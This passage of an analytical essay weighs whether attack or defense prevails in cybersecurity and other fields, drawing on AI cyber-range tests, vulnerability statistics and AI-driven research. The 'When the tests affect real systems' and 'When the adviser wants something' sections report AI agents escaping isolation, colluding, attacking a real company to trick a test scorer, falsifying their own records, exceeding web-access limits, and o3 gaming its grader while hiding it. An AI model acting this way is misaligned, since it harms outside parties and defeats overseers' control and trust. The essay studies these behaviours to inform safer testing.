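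*Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Max Lamparth and colleagues, compared AI models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The experts and models broadly agreed, but they differed significantly on particular actions, and changes to the scenario strongly affected the models' choices.

A war game can test whether a given balance between attack and defense leads to war, but it can't reveal the actual balance, because its designers decide what happens when somebody attacks. Researchers could repeat one game hundreds of times, changing only the resources needed to attack relative to those needed to defend, and see whether independent powers still fight when they would lose more than they gain by attacking. The result would carry over to technological maturity only if the players chose roughly as future rulers or their AI systems would. It would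 also have to hold under different wording and deadlines, and Payne's result did not hold when the deadline changed.

A red-team test attacks an actual system, so one success proves that the system is vulnerable, but failed attempts are much weaker evidence that it is secure. The specification proposed earlier allows each attempt at most about a one-in-800,000 chance of success. If n independent attempts all fail, we can be 95% confident that the chance of success is below about 3/n, so showing that it is below one in 800,000 would take about 2.4 million failed attempts. Even then, a cleverer attacker might succeed on the first try. The result would hold at technological maturity only if the attackers, defenders and system in the test all resembled their mature versions.

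### The Zero Energy test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests advanced AI models on "cyber ranges", simulated computer networks that a model has to attack without human help. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 1, 2026) reports results from its hardest range, Zero Energy, which imitates the network of a company doing sensitive research. Unlike on earlier ranges, AISI did not deliberately leave a way in, and security experts reviewed the design.

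Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, and Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, give these figures for the three OpenAI models that AISI tested:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

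The five hours in Constantin's headline were GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which cost about $50. Both Astra models did original security research, which AISI had not seen on its ranges before. They formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools. Progress has been fast. A model first completed The Last Ones, an easier range with 32 steps, only in April. AISI estimated that range would take a human expert about 20 hours.

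Twelve successes in twelve runs is strong evidence that the model can usually do this. If its true success rate were below 78%, a streak that long would happen less than 5% of the time. But the result comes from one network under unusual conditions. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse to help with hacking. The network had automatic protections, but no person or AI was watching for intruders and responding. As AISI had noted about earlier ranges, this means a model is not penalized for actions that would set off alarms. Zorz adds that the network was smaller than most companies' and had no real users or cloud services, and that AISI had turned off one standard Windows protection because it worked badly inside the simulation.

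AISI also set up the network incorrectly, which gave the models more access to its internal systems than intended. The models had no passwords, but they effectively started as attackers who already had a foothold. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the next version will test attackers who start outside the network separately from those who start with a foothold. Until then, nobody knows how often these models would have got in from outside.

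The choice of target also matters. Irregular, a company that tests the security risks of AI models, had examined GPT-6 Astra a few months earlier. Its report, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, found that the model could meaningfully threaten real systems, but that its abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". The same model then beat AISI's hardened network in every completed run. Both results could be correct, because the tests used different targets and gave the model different amounts of time and money and different tools.

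### From an attack test to a balance test

Zero Energy gives the price of a successful attack against one fixed defense, while the balance between attack and defense depends on how much more a defender would have to spend to make that attack fail. The five months that AISI and its partners spent on the range should not be compared with the $168, since much of that work went into building a network to test.

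AISI or another tester could measure this by adding a defender to the same network. Before the attack, an AI model would get a budget to find and repair weaknesses. During the attack, a second model would watch for intruders and could shut them out, as long as the company's ordinary services kept running. The testers would repeat the contest with defense budgets of, say, $0, $200, $2,000 and $20,000, and vary the attacker's budget in the same way. This would give a success rate for each pair of budgets instead of a single price.

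The grid would show whether the balance changes as both sides spend more. If $2,000 of defense cut the attacker's success rate from 100% to 5%, and multiplying both budgets by ten cut it to 0.1%, the balance would be shifting toward defense as spending grew. If the success rate stayed at 5%, more money on both sides would leave the defender no safer. The contests in *Cybersecurity AI* already had AI on both sides, but a study of the balance at technological maturity needs to measure how the result changes with money and with better models.

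The testers should also record what kind of weakness the attacker used. One repair to a flaw in a product that millions of companies use protects all of them, at a tiny cost to each, but if the weakness was a mistake in how one company set up its network, every other company still has to look for its own mistakes.

### What defenders have done with AI

In August 2025 DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the final of a contest for AI systems that find and repair flaws without human help. The organizers had planted flaws in widely used software. The finalists' systems found 54 of them and repaired 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted.

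Larger results followed in 2026, when Mozilla reported in *The zero-days are numbered* that one release of its Firefox browser fixed 271 flaws that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had found. By November, Richard Horne, the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), was describing the same trend across the industry. He said that major companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, had fixed more than a thousand in a month (Martin 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

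AI also helps find mistakes in how people set systems up. AISI had several models spend two weeks looking for problems in a test version of its own research platform. They found several real ones, including one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users, and AISI fixed them.

Formal verification goes further than searching for flaws by proving that a program meets its specification. The best-known example is seL4, the core of a small operating system. Its developers completed the main proof in 2009, after roughly 20 person-years of work. The proof had about 200,000 lines, or 23 for each of the roughly 8,700 lines of code. In a later DARPA program, engineers put seL4 on an unmanned helicopter and gave professional hackers control of one part of its computer. The hackers could not get from there to the flight controls.

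Verifying such a small program took 20 person-years, so verifying everything this way would be impractical. AI that writes proofs could change that. Defenders would not have to trust the AI, because a computer can check its proofs, but they would still have to trust the assumptions behind them. In 2018 researchers announced Spectre, a family of attacks that extract secrets by exploiting techniques processors use to save time. A program proven to match its specification could still leak information this way, because the proof rested on the assumption that the processor would not reveal it.

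### Can defenders run out of flaws to fix?

Mozilla argued that software flaws are finite and that defenders can now hope to find them all. Their success depends on whether programmers add new flaws as fast as defenders remove old ones, and it may decide the long-run balance between attack and defense in cybersecurity.

If conditions are steady, the number of flaws open to attack at any moment is

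N = c × (T₁ + T₂)

where c is the number of new flaws released each year, T₁ is the average number of years before defenders discover a flaw, and T₂ is the average time they then take to repair it everywhere. Suppose programmers release 1,000 flaws a year, and defenders take two years to discover each one and five weeks (0.1 years) to repair it. Then about 2,100 are open at any time. If AI cuts the time to discovery to four days, the number falls to about 110, and nearly all of those are flaws that defenders know about but have not repaired everywhere. Faster discovery can do little more. But if programmers also use the AI before release and catch 99% of the flaws, only about one is open at any time.

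There is good evidence that code has fewer flaws left to find as it ages. *Milk or Wine* (Ozment and Schechter, 2006) followed OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for seven and a half years. Of the flaws reported, 62% were already in the first version studied, and reports of these became rarer over time. Google found in 2024 that five-year-old code in its products had 3.4 to 7.4 times fewer memory errors per line than new code. Memory errors are a common type of flaw in which a program reads or writes data in the wrong place.

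Google also reduced the number of new flaws by writing more of the new code for Android, its phone software, in programming languages that rule out most memory errors. It left most of the old code alone. The share of Android's security flaws that came from memory errors fell from 76% in 2019 to 24% in 2024. Preventing most flaws of one kind matters more for technological maturity than repairing individual flaws.

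Some of the evidence on the other side comes from attackers' private collections. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND studied more than 200 secret flaws and the programs that exploit them. These lasted an average of 6.9 years before becoming public, and in a typical year outsiders discovered only about 5.7% of a collection. If many people search for years and rarely find the same flaws, a great many must remain. But those searchers were human, and Garfinkel and Dafoe suggested that highly optimized search tools may find the same flaws more often.

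Record numbers of repairs fit both views, since they could mean that defenders are clearing a backlog or that the supply is enormous. Ecologists have a method that could help tell these apart. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. If two independent searches of the same code find n₁ and n₂ flaws, and m flaws appear in both, the estimated total is

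n₁ × n₂ / m

If two teams find 100 flaws each and 50 of those flaws are the same, the estimated total is about 200, and defenders are well on the way to finding them all. If only 5 are the same, the estimate is about 2,000. Similar AI tools would find the same easy flaws and make the estimate too low, so the teams should use tools that work differently. The study would be cheap, and repeating it each year on old and new code would show whether flaws are running out.

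The price of finding a flaw is much less informative. *The falling cost of a hack*, by Xint, a company that sells AI tools for finding flaws, describes tests of publicly available models on a serious flaw in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. No model could find it in May 2026. One found it for $43 in July, and a test in September took 13 minutes and cost $4.24. Criminals can now afford such a search, but so can Google, which can also run it before releasing the code.

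### Who can use AI more freely?

Defense requires acting on flaws as well as finding them. Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argued in September 2026 that this favors attackers. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports his view that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. Chismon started from a maxim of the security researcher Halvar Flake, that attackers' problems are technical while defenders' problems are political.

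This might be true because defenders have more to lose from an AI agent's mistakes. A hospital whose agent crashes its own server may have to cancel operations, so it will want a person to approve each change. A criminal's agent doesn't have to wait for approval, because crashing a server loses the criminal only one target among thousands.

*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* adds that many organizations depend on old software, have few security staff and install patches slowly. Some have been safe mainly because they were not worth an attacker's time. That protection disappears when AI makes attacks almost free. In the formula above, AI lowers T₁ while T₂ stays high for these organizations. Publishing a patch can make them less safe for a while, because attackers can study it to find the flaw.

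Events in late 2026 fit this account. In early November the NCSC had seen no rise in attacks to match the surge in repairs. Three weeks later it reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI, though none of the weaknesses involved were new (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The attacks had become faster, cheaper and more persistent, but they used weaknesses that the victims could have fixed.

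Much of this is about the transition to advanced AI, and would tell us little about maturity even if we could measure it perfectly:

| What helps | Who gains now | Would it last to maturity? |
|---|---|---|
| A backlog of old flaws that AI can find cheaply | Attackers | No, once defenders have repaired or replaced the old code |
| Slow installation of repairs | Attackers | Probably not, if updates become automatic and reliable |
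| Freedom to let AI act without approval | Attackers | Partly, since defenders will always have more to lose from a mistake |
| Needing only one way in | Attackers | Yes, unless defenders can close every way in |
| Searching code before release | Defenders | Yes |
| One repair protecting every user | Defenders | Yes, where many people use the same software |
| People who can be fooled, bribed or threatened | Attackers | Yes, but only where a person has the power to let an attacker in |

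Maturity might also reduce the number of new software flaws. Programmers change software largely because they have thought of something better, and a civilization that had invented nearly everything would have less reason to change it. It could keep the same programs for centuries, search them for flaws with enormous computers and prove what it could about them. On balance, this makes defense more likely to win in the software itself, though that is far from certain. Secure software would not protect a power plant from a bomb or an operator from blackmail. Defenders would also have to get through the transition, when attackers have most of the advantages in the table.

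### When the tests affect real systems

Testing inside computers is meant to be the safe way to study attacks. In 2026 several tests harmed or intruded on people outside them.

The largest incident began in July, when OpenAI started tens of thousands of AI agents on a hacking test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with the AI safety group Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate managed to communicate, exchanging over 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and data. Many of the agents had tasks that, by mistake, were impossible to solve honestly. The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it.

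This safety failure also made the test results less reliable. Some agents worked on ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and METR found falsified entries in roughly 7% of the records it examined, though all were small in scale. If agents can find out how a test is scored and alter its records, a high score may not show that they can do the task. A low score could also be misleading if an agent had a reason to hide its abilities.

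AISI had its own incident that month. It had given agents access to the live internet and turned off some of their safety filters to find out what they could do. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, in 10 of 122 runs of one hacking challenge, an agent took unauthorized action against real people or organizations. AISI noticed unusual data leaving its systems on July 28 and contained the problem within about an hour.

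The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* describes evaluations in which testers told Anthropic's Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access. But a setup mistake had connected it to the real internet, and in four separate runs, one version of Claude attacked a real company's website. Telling a model that its targets are imaginary is therefore dangerous if there is any chance that they are real.

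Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, describes less serious cases. Claude had exploited a basic flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and worked around restrictions on access to data. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal but cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a system the company had also built, which monitors for attempts to escape from a test and blocks them before they take effect.

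None of these incidents came close to a catastrophe, and testers can prevent many like them, for example by keeping the internet off, as AISI did throughout the Zero Energy test. But a study of the balance between attack and defense would need a very large number of runs. At AISI's July rate of 10 incidents in 122 attempts, the 2.4 million attempts calculated earlier would produce nearly 200,000 incidents. That rate came from one challenge with open internet access, so an isolated test should have a far lower one. Even if only one attempt in a million led to an escape, there would be two or three escapes on average.

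The most informative tests are also the riskiest, since they use the strongest models with their safeguards off. A program that is meant to avoid dangerous experiments should treat these tests as dangerous experiments themselves. At a minimum, it should:

- run attacks on machines with no physical connection to the internet, so that a mistake in the settings can't create one;
- check beforehand that every task has an honest solution, and let agents report that a task is impossible without losing points;
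- keep records on separate machines that the agents can't reach;
- start with a few agents and add more only after people have examined what the first ones did;
- give someone outside the research team the authority to stop the test;
- decide in advance which results to publish, since a working attack on a realistic network may also work on real ones.

These rules make the research slower, more expensive and somewhat less realistic, because most real networks are connected to the internet. The lost realism is a small problem for a question about technological maturity, since the details of today's internet are unlikely to matter by then. Researchers can still use an isolated network to measure how success changes with each side's spending.

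### Why biology and nanotechnology are harder

A simulated company network runs real operating systems with real flaws, so an attack that works there may work unchanged elsewhere. A simulated cell, however, is only a description of a cell, and it leaves out whatever its designers did not know.

Modeling even a simple organism takes a lot of work. In 2012, Jonathan Karr and colleagues published the first computer model of an entire organism that included every gene whose function was known. The organism was a bacterium with only 525 genes, but the model needed more than 1,900 measured quantities, drawn from over 900 publications. A person has about 20,000 protein-coding genes and trillions of cells that affect one another. Mirror bacteria are even harder to model, because researchers can't take measurements from an organism that nobody has made.

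A simulation that starts from physics needs fewer of these measurements but takes far too much computation. Programs that follow individual atoms usually advance about two millionths of a billionth of a second at a time, so simulating one second takes about 500 trillion steps, and infections develop over days. In nanotechnology, engineers can simulate a small, stiff machine part with some confidence, but they have no working molecular factory to check their simulations of one against. More computing power would help in both fields, but researchers could still leave something out without knowing it, as Castle Bravo's designers did.

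Researchers can run physical red-team tests when they can use a harmless substitute. They can release safe particles in a building to test its filters, or check whether a hospital would notice the first patients in an imaginary outbreak. Other tests can be run entirely on a computer. In a 2025 paper in *Science*, Bruce Wittmann and colleagues used AI to redesign proteins of concern and checked whether the software that DNA suppliers use to screen orders would flag the new versions. Some of the software missed many of them. After developers improved the software, it caught on average about 97% of the designs that seemed most likely to work. The team never made the proteins, so the test measured how well suppliers could detect a suspicious order, but not how many of the designs would have been dangerous.

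## What AI researchers could add, and whether to trust them

A thorough study of the balance between attack and defense at technological maturity would take an enormous amount of calculation, design and argument, and few people work on the subject. AI could do much of this work. In 2026, large teams of AI agents began to answer theoretical questions that mathematicians had been stuck on for generations. So if people have failed to work something out in advance, that is now weaker evidence that it can't be done.

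### What 10,000 agents did in 88 hours

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians did not know whether a fluid that obeys them and starts out moving smoothly could reach infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company's AI agents proved in September that it can:

1. OpenAI gave different versions of the problem to separate groups of agents. Some groups tried to prove that the fluid always stays smooth, and others that it can break down.
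2. Other agents tried easier problems. Nearly 100 of them took about 50 hours to prove that a breakdown can happen in the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity.
3. OpenAI's researchers took this as a sign that Navier–Stokes was within reach. They moved agents over from other problems and gave them the Euler proof.
4. The researchers used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others.
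5. About 88 hours after the start, a group of roughly 10,000 agents found a smooth outside force that makes a fluid at rest break down.
6. Another model took 17 hours to write the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

If all 10,000 agents had run for the full 88 hours, they would have done about 100 years of uninterrupted work. OpenAI executives said the work cost "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). A government could afford to fund as much work on each of dozens of questions about attack and defense.

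Researchers could copy the plan as well as the scale. Some agents would try to prove that defenders can affordably stop a whole class of attacks, and others would try to prove the opposite. But the second group would be searching for the most destructive weapon possible, and might find it. It would be safer to ask that group only to find mistakes in the first group's proofs, which requires much less detail about how to build a weapon.

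More agents also produce more work to check. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI released a collection of AI-generated mathematical results on October 6. The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had undermined one argument and the work that depended on it. It also revised fourteen others that day.

### How fast AI-run research is improving

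OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) measures how much the company's agents help with AI research. The Rundown AI reports that the agents' success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Part of the rise may have come from researchers learning which tasks to hand over. Success also varied widely by type of task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) gives a success rate of 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for the complex code that runs finished models.

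OpenAI's researchers still criticized the agents' judgment about research. This weakness matters more in studying whether attack or defense will win at technological maturity than in mathematics, where somebody has usually stated the problem already.

METR, which evaluates AI models independently of their developers, spent 11 weeks examining research at Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. METR's estimate of the pace falls from about 1.9 times the old rate to 1.4 times when it includes other companies' models, and much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear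 answers.

AI agents are unusually well suited to AI research because they can often run an experiment on a computer and get a score within hours. Progress could be much slower on questions about the worst possible pathogen, or about how a world government would behave after 200 years, because nobody can score the answers.

### What anyone could check

Mathematical proofs are the easiest AI contribution to trust. A computer can check every step of a Lean proof, so readers don't need to trust the author's skill or honesty. Scientific American wrote that certification in Lean "all but guarantees" that the Navier–Stokes proof is correct. Researchers could ask AI for similar proofs of how fast a particular code-breaking method slows down as the key gets longer.

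People still have to check that the proven statement describes the real world. The Navier–Stokes equations treat a fluid as continuous and ignore its molecules. No real fluid can move infinitely fast, so the proof shows where the equations stop describing real fluids. Similarly, a computer could verify every line of Freitas's calculation about replicators and waste heat without detecting that his figure of 100 megajoules per kilogram may be a thousand times too high for a mature technology.

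Simulators can test some designs, such as a stiff machine part or the defenses of a computer network. But an AI searching through millions of designs for the one with the best score will also find designs that succeed only because of errors in the simulator. A second simulator, built by other people on different approximations, would catch many of these, but not the ones that rely on an error both simulators share.

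Other claims have to be tested in a laboratory. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published on November 24, describes a test of whether the company's general-purpose models could design new proteins. GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins meant to attach to five targets, and specialized models supplied the sequences and helped choose which ones to test. 凤凰网's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the results. Of the 322 designs tested, 35 attached to their targets, or about 11%. RFdiffusion, a specialized design model, had a 19% success rate in its original paper. When GPT-6 models redesigned parts of existing antibodies, about two-thirds of the new versions still worked.

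Almost nine in ten of the designs that looked good enough to test failed. This is no great obstacle if testing is cheap, because a laboratory that tests 20 designs has a 90% chance of finding at least one that works, assuming each succeeds independently. Without testing, the errors compound. A future device that depended on three independent predictions of this kind, each with about an 11% chance of being right, would work about once in 770 attempts.

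Laboratories can also test defenses much more freely than attacks. Researchers can test whether an antibody attaches to a harmless fragment of a virus, but nobody should build a civilization-ending pathogen to check an AI's description of it. AI researchers are therefore likely to produce better evidence about which defenses work than about the worst attack those defenses would have to stop.

The hardest judgments to check are about how societies would respond, such as how many people would try to destroy civilization, how much surveillance a population would tolerate, and whether a central authority would stay decent once nobody could remove it. AI can search history for comparable cases and run thousands of war games. But two honest and capable systems might still disagree, and no proof or experiment could show which was right before people had lived under the chosen security arrangement.

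On a single planet, the answer probably depends more on biology and these social judgments than on mathematics, so thousands of AI agents thinking for a week would help least with the most important parts. They could help more by finding ways around the difficult parts, for example by proving that a certain standard of air cleaning stops every particle above a given size.

### When the adviser wants something

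Developers train AI models partly by reinforcement learning, in which an automatic grader scores a model's attempts and training strengthens whatever behavior scored well. The model may learn to do what its developers intended, or it may learn to work out what the grader will score highly. Both tend to produce the same behavior, because the grader usually gives high scores to what the developers intended.

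Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell them apart. They trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. One copy learned that its grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

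A late version of OpenAI's o3 model broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version from the same training run, the figures were 40% and 24%. More training had made the model more responsive to what it believed the grader rewarded. Neither version had received safety training, so released models may behave better.

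A government that commissions a study from a model like this may receive a better-argued version of its own opinion. For example, if officials seem to want a worldwide surveillance system, the model may conclude that offense wins.

Researchers could test for this by adapting the same experiment. They would train one copy of the AI to believe that its sponsor wants to hear that attack wins, and another to believe the opposite, then give both the same evidence. If the copies reached different conclusions, the researchers should discard both.

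This test can't detect a preference that both copies share. A misaligned AI, meaning one with goals its developers did not intend, might strongly prefer one security architecture. It might favor centralized security, which would probably rely on one vast AI-run system that it could try to capture, or pluralistic security, which would leave it more places to operate unobserved.

The interests of companies and governments are easier to guess. A country that leads in AI would probably run any central authority, so it gains if everyone believes that attack wins. Its weaker rivals gain from the opposite belief.

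Suppose attack and defense seem equally likely to win, and an honest AI would be right 90% of the time, but there is a 30% chance that the AI's makers built it to report that attack wins whatever the evidence. If it reports that attack wins, the probability that attack does win rises only to about 72%. A report that defense wins would raise the probability of defense winning to 90%, because the biased version would never report that. An answer that goes against the interests of the AI's makers therefore deserves more weight, but this doesn't help with a misaligned AI whose preference nobody knows.

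### What four checks can catch

**Independent teams.** Suppose three teams each have a 20% chance of getting a yes-or-no question wrong. If their errors are independent and all three agree, they are right about 98% of the time. If half of each team's errors instead come from a mistake that all three share, a unanimous answer is right only about 86% of the time.

AI models trained by different companies learn from much of the same text, so they are likely to share mistakes. Separate teams can catch a slip in reasoning, but they are much less likely to catch an attack that is missing from all their models' training text. Teams may not choose what to study independently, either. Scientific American reported that before OpenAI's announcement, the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had used Anthropic's models to prove a breakdown in a different version of the Euler equations,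 and had checked their proof in Lean. OpenAI says that it began its own effort after hearing a rumor that turned out to be about them. Buckmaster suspects that OpenAI also knew which method they were using, which OpenAI denies.

**Adversarial review.** Reviewers who want to find mistakes can catch overconfidence if they can see the evidence. In May, METR (2026) found that one of Anthropic's risk reports did not adequately support its conclusion. In its next report, in August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR read both versions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR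 agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models was low, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the company's threshold for an early warning.

Review works less well if the author is much more capable than the reviewer. People would then need other AI systems to review the work, and those systems might share the author's preferences or cooperate with it, as OpenAI's supposedly isolated agents did with each other in July. Reviewers also have only their own judgment to check a social forecast against.

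**Seeded questions.** Researchers can mix in questions whose answers they already know, such as questions about unpublished laboratory results or about proofs in which they have inserted an error. An AI that distorts one answer in ten has a 0.5% chance of getting through 50 such questions undetected (0.9⁵⁰). But an AI that is honest about everything except the choice of architecture would pass them all, and researchers can't seed questions about technological maturity because they don't know the answers. The questions must also be hard enough to be informative, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities of the newest models are getting harder to measure.

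Anyone can check a published argument for false steps, whatever the AI's motives were. Reading the private notes a model makes while it works is less reliable. In tests designed to reveal models acting to please their graders, Højmark and colleagues found that two versions of o3 did so in 39–42% of cases but wrote about their graders in only 30–32%, so some of those actions came without any written sign. Some models also recognized that researchers were testing them and chose the answer they thought would look good.

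An AI could mislead people into believing that defense will win without stating anything false. It could list 49 attacks, describe a working defense against each, and omit the fiftieth. No check is good at catching omissions, but the best is probably a separately trained AI rewarded for finding missing attacks.

### What rival governments would need

Suppose an American AI reported that attack wins at maturity and that only a central authority could keep civilization safe. China's government would have good reason to suspect a bid for world domination, even if the report were correct. For both governments to accept one answer, they would probably need at least the following:

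- an agreed question, with a statement from each government, before the work starts, of what result would change its mind;
- computer-checkable proofs wherever possible, which each could verify on its own machines;
- the same answer from AI systems that each government had trained or thoroughly inspected itself;
- equal access to the evidence, including the parts too dangerous to publish;
- a way to use AI without revealing their weaknesses to whoever runs it.

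Equal access would be hard to arrange. Anthropic let METR see a great deal but, to avoid helping other AI developers, redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Readers have to take METR's word for what the missing parts contain. A rival power would not accept that arrangement, though customers may.

The dispute over the Navier–Stokes proof illustrates the privacy problem. Axios says the underlying worry is whether scientists can safely use AI companies' tools to work on unpublished discoveries. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the two mathematicians' work before its release. It thinks it unlikely that anonymized data from the mathematicians' use of its products helped improve its models, but it cannot rule this out. A defense ministry would not accept that uncertainty about a list of its own vulnerabilities.

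The AI-enforced treaties in MacAskill's essay for Forethought would require each country to verify that all the other's military and police AI was loyal to the treaty. To do this, they would need to read an AI's goals from its internal workings, which researchers cannot yet do reliably. If researchers learn how, governments could use the same methods to check whether an AI adviser is honest. Until then, rivals are more likely to agree on narrow findings they can verify for themselves, such as the danger of mirror bacteria, than on the overall balance between attack and defense at technological maturity.

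### Should we wait for superintelligence?

If AI is improving this fast, research done today may seem pointless. A superintelligence, meaning an AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual work, could presumably redo decades of human effort in days. One option is therefore to wait for a superintelligence, ask it whether attack or defense wins, and then choose how to secure civilization.

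This is a good argument when the work is pure theory, because it would make little sense to spend ten years on a proof that a later system could find in an afternoon. But the plan works only if people can still choose freely once they have the answer.

AI researchers may not be able to answer the question before the choice is made. The first company or country with AI that can answer it would also have AI that gives it a large military advantage, which it would be unlikely to leave unused. People would then learn the answer only during the struggle that determines how civilization is secured.

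This could happen soon. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if AI has doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, it must have sped up the researchers themselves far more. Progress comes from computing power as well as better algorithms, so algorithms must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast as before. Finding better algorithms takes both labor and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the labor must have sped up by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. Allowing for ideas getting harder to find, Cotra estimates a speedup of roughly ten times, with a great deal of uncertainty. If the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary on AI that might improve itself, that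 METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating.

Relying on a superintelligence's answer would also be a commitment, because if people can't check the answer, following it means letting the AI, or whoever controls it, choose the architecture.

Supporters of waiting can reply that even a short interval might hold a great deal of research. According to *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, some economic models predict that automated AI research would compress many years of progress into months. Cotra's model gives a rough way to estimate how much research would fit. If AI makes the thinking L times faster but experiments go no faster, research as a whole speeds up by a factor of

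L^a

where a is the importance of thinking relative to experiments, from 0 to 1. Cotra's assumption that the two matter equally corresponds to a = 0.5. An interval of six months would then hold this much research at the old pace:

| Speed-up of thinking | Pure theory (a = 1) | Equal parts (a = 0.5) | Mostly experiment (a = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 5 years | 1.6 years | 8 months |
| 100 times | 50 years | 5 years | 10 months |
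| 1,000 times | 500 years | 16 years | 12 months |

So the reply is strong for mathematics but weak for biology. Even the last column may be too optimistic, because in the formula faster thinking can always make up for some missing experiments, while in practice some steps take a fixed time. An animal study of chronic illness may take two years, and governments may need another year to negotiate, however fast their advisers think.

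An interval is long enough only if it exceeds the time needed for the slowest steps that nobody can speed up. People can make a short interval more useful by taking those steps now. They can agree on the question, measure the quantities that every later calculation will need, build secure laboratories, and work out how rivals would check each other's results. If these steps would take three years, a one-year interval is nearly useless unless people start early. Finishing all but six months of the work beforehand would leave half a year for research.

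Governments and AI companies could also make the interval longer. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. For this purpose, a slowdown would be most valuable after AI can do most of the theoretical work but before any system lets its owner impose an architecture on everyone else. There may be no such period, since the same improvements could bring both abilities at once. If there is one, the leading developers would have to recognize it and hold back when they had the most to gain by continuing.

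## How accurate such predictions have been

Nobody can score a forecast of the mature balance between attack and defense, whether people or AI systems make it, until long after civilization has chosen a security architecture. But we can score older forecasts about whether attack or defense would win, because events have since tested them. There are only a few, and none extends more than a few decades ahead, but they show which kinds of reasoning tend to fail.

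### The offensive that stalled

Before 1914, most European general staffs expected attackers to win the next war quickly. Germany planned to defeat France in about six weeks and then turn on Russia. The French army taught its officers that infantry with enough spirit could cross ground swept by modern rifles and machine guns. This belief had some support, since Japanese infantry had taken entrenched Russian positions in 1904 and 1905, though with terrible losses.

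About 27,000 French soldiers died on August 22, 1914. By winter the armies had dug trenches from the English Channel to Switzerland, and for more than three years attacks rarely moved the line more than a few miles. Hammes (2021), in *The Tactical Defense Becomes Dominant Again*, blames military leaders for ignoring the lessons of the Crimean, Boer and Russo-Japanese wars.

At least one person, the Polish banker Jan Bloch, read the evidence correctly. In a six-volume work of 1898, he argued that rapid-fire rifles and trenches would make frontal attacks suicidal, and that a great war would drag on until it exhausted whole societies. He hoped that governments would see this and avoid such a war, but they went to war in 1914.

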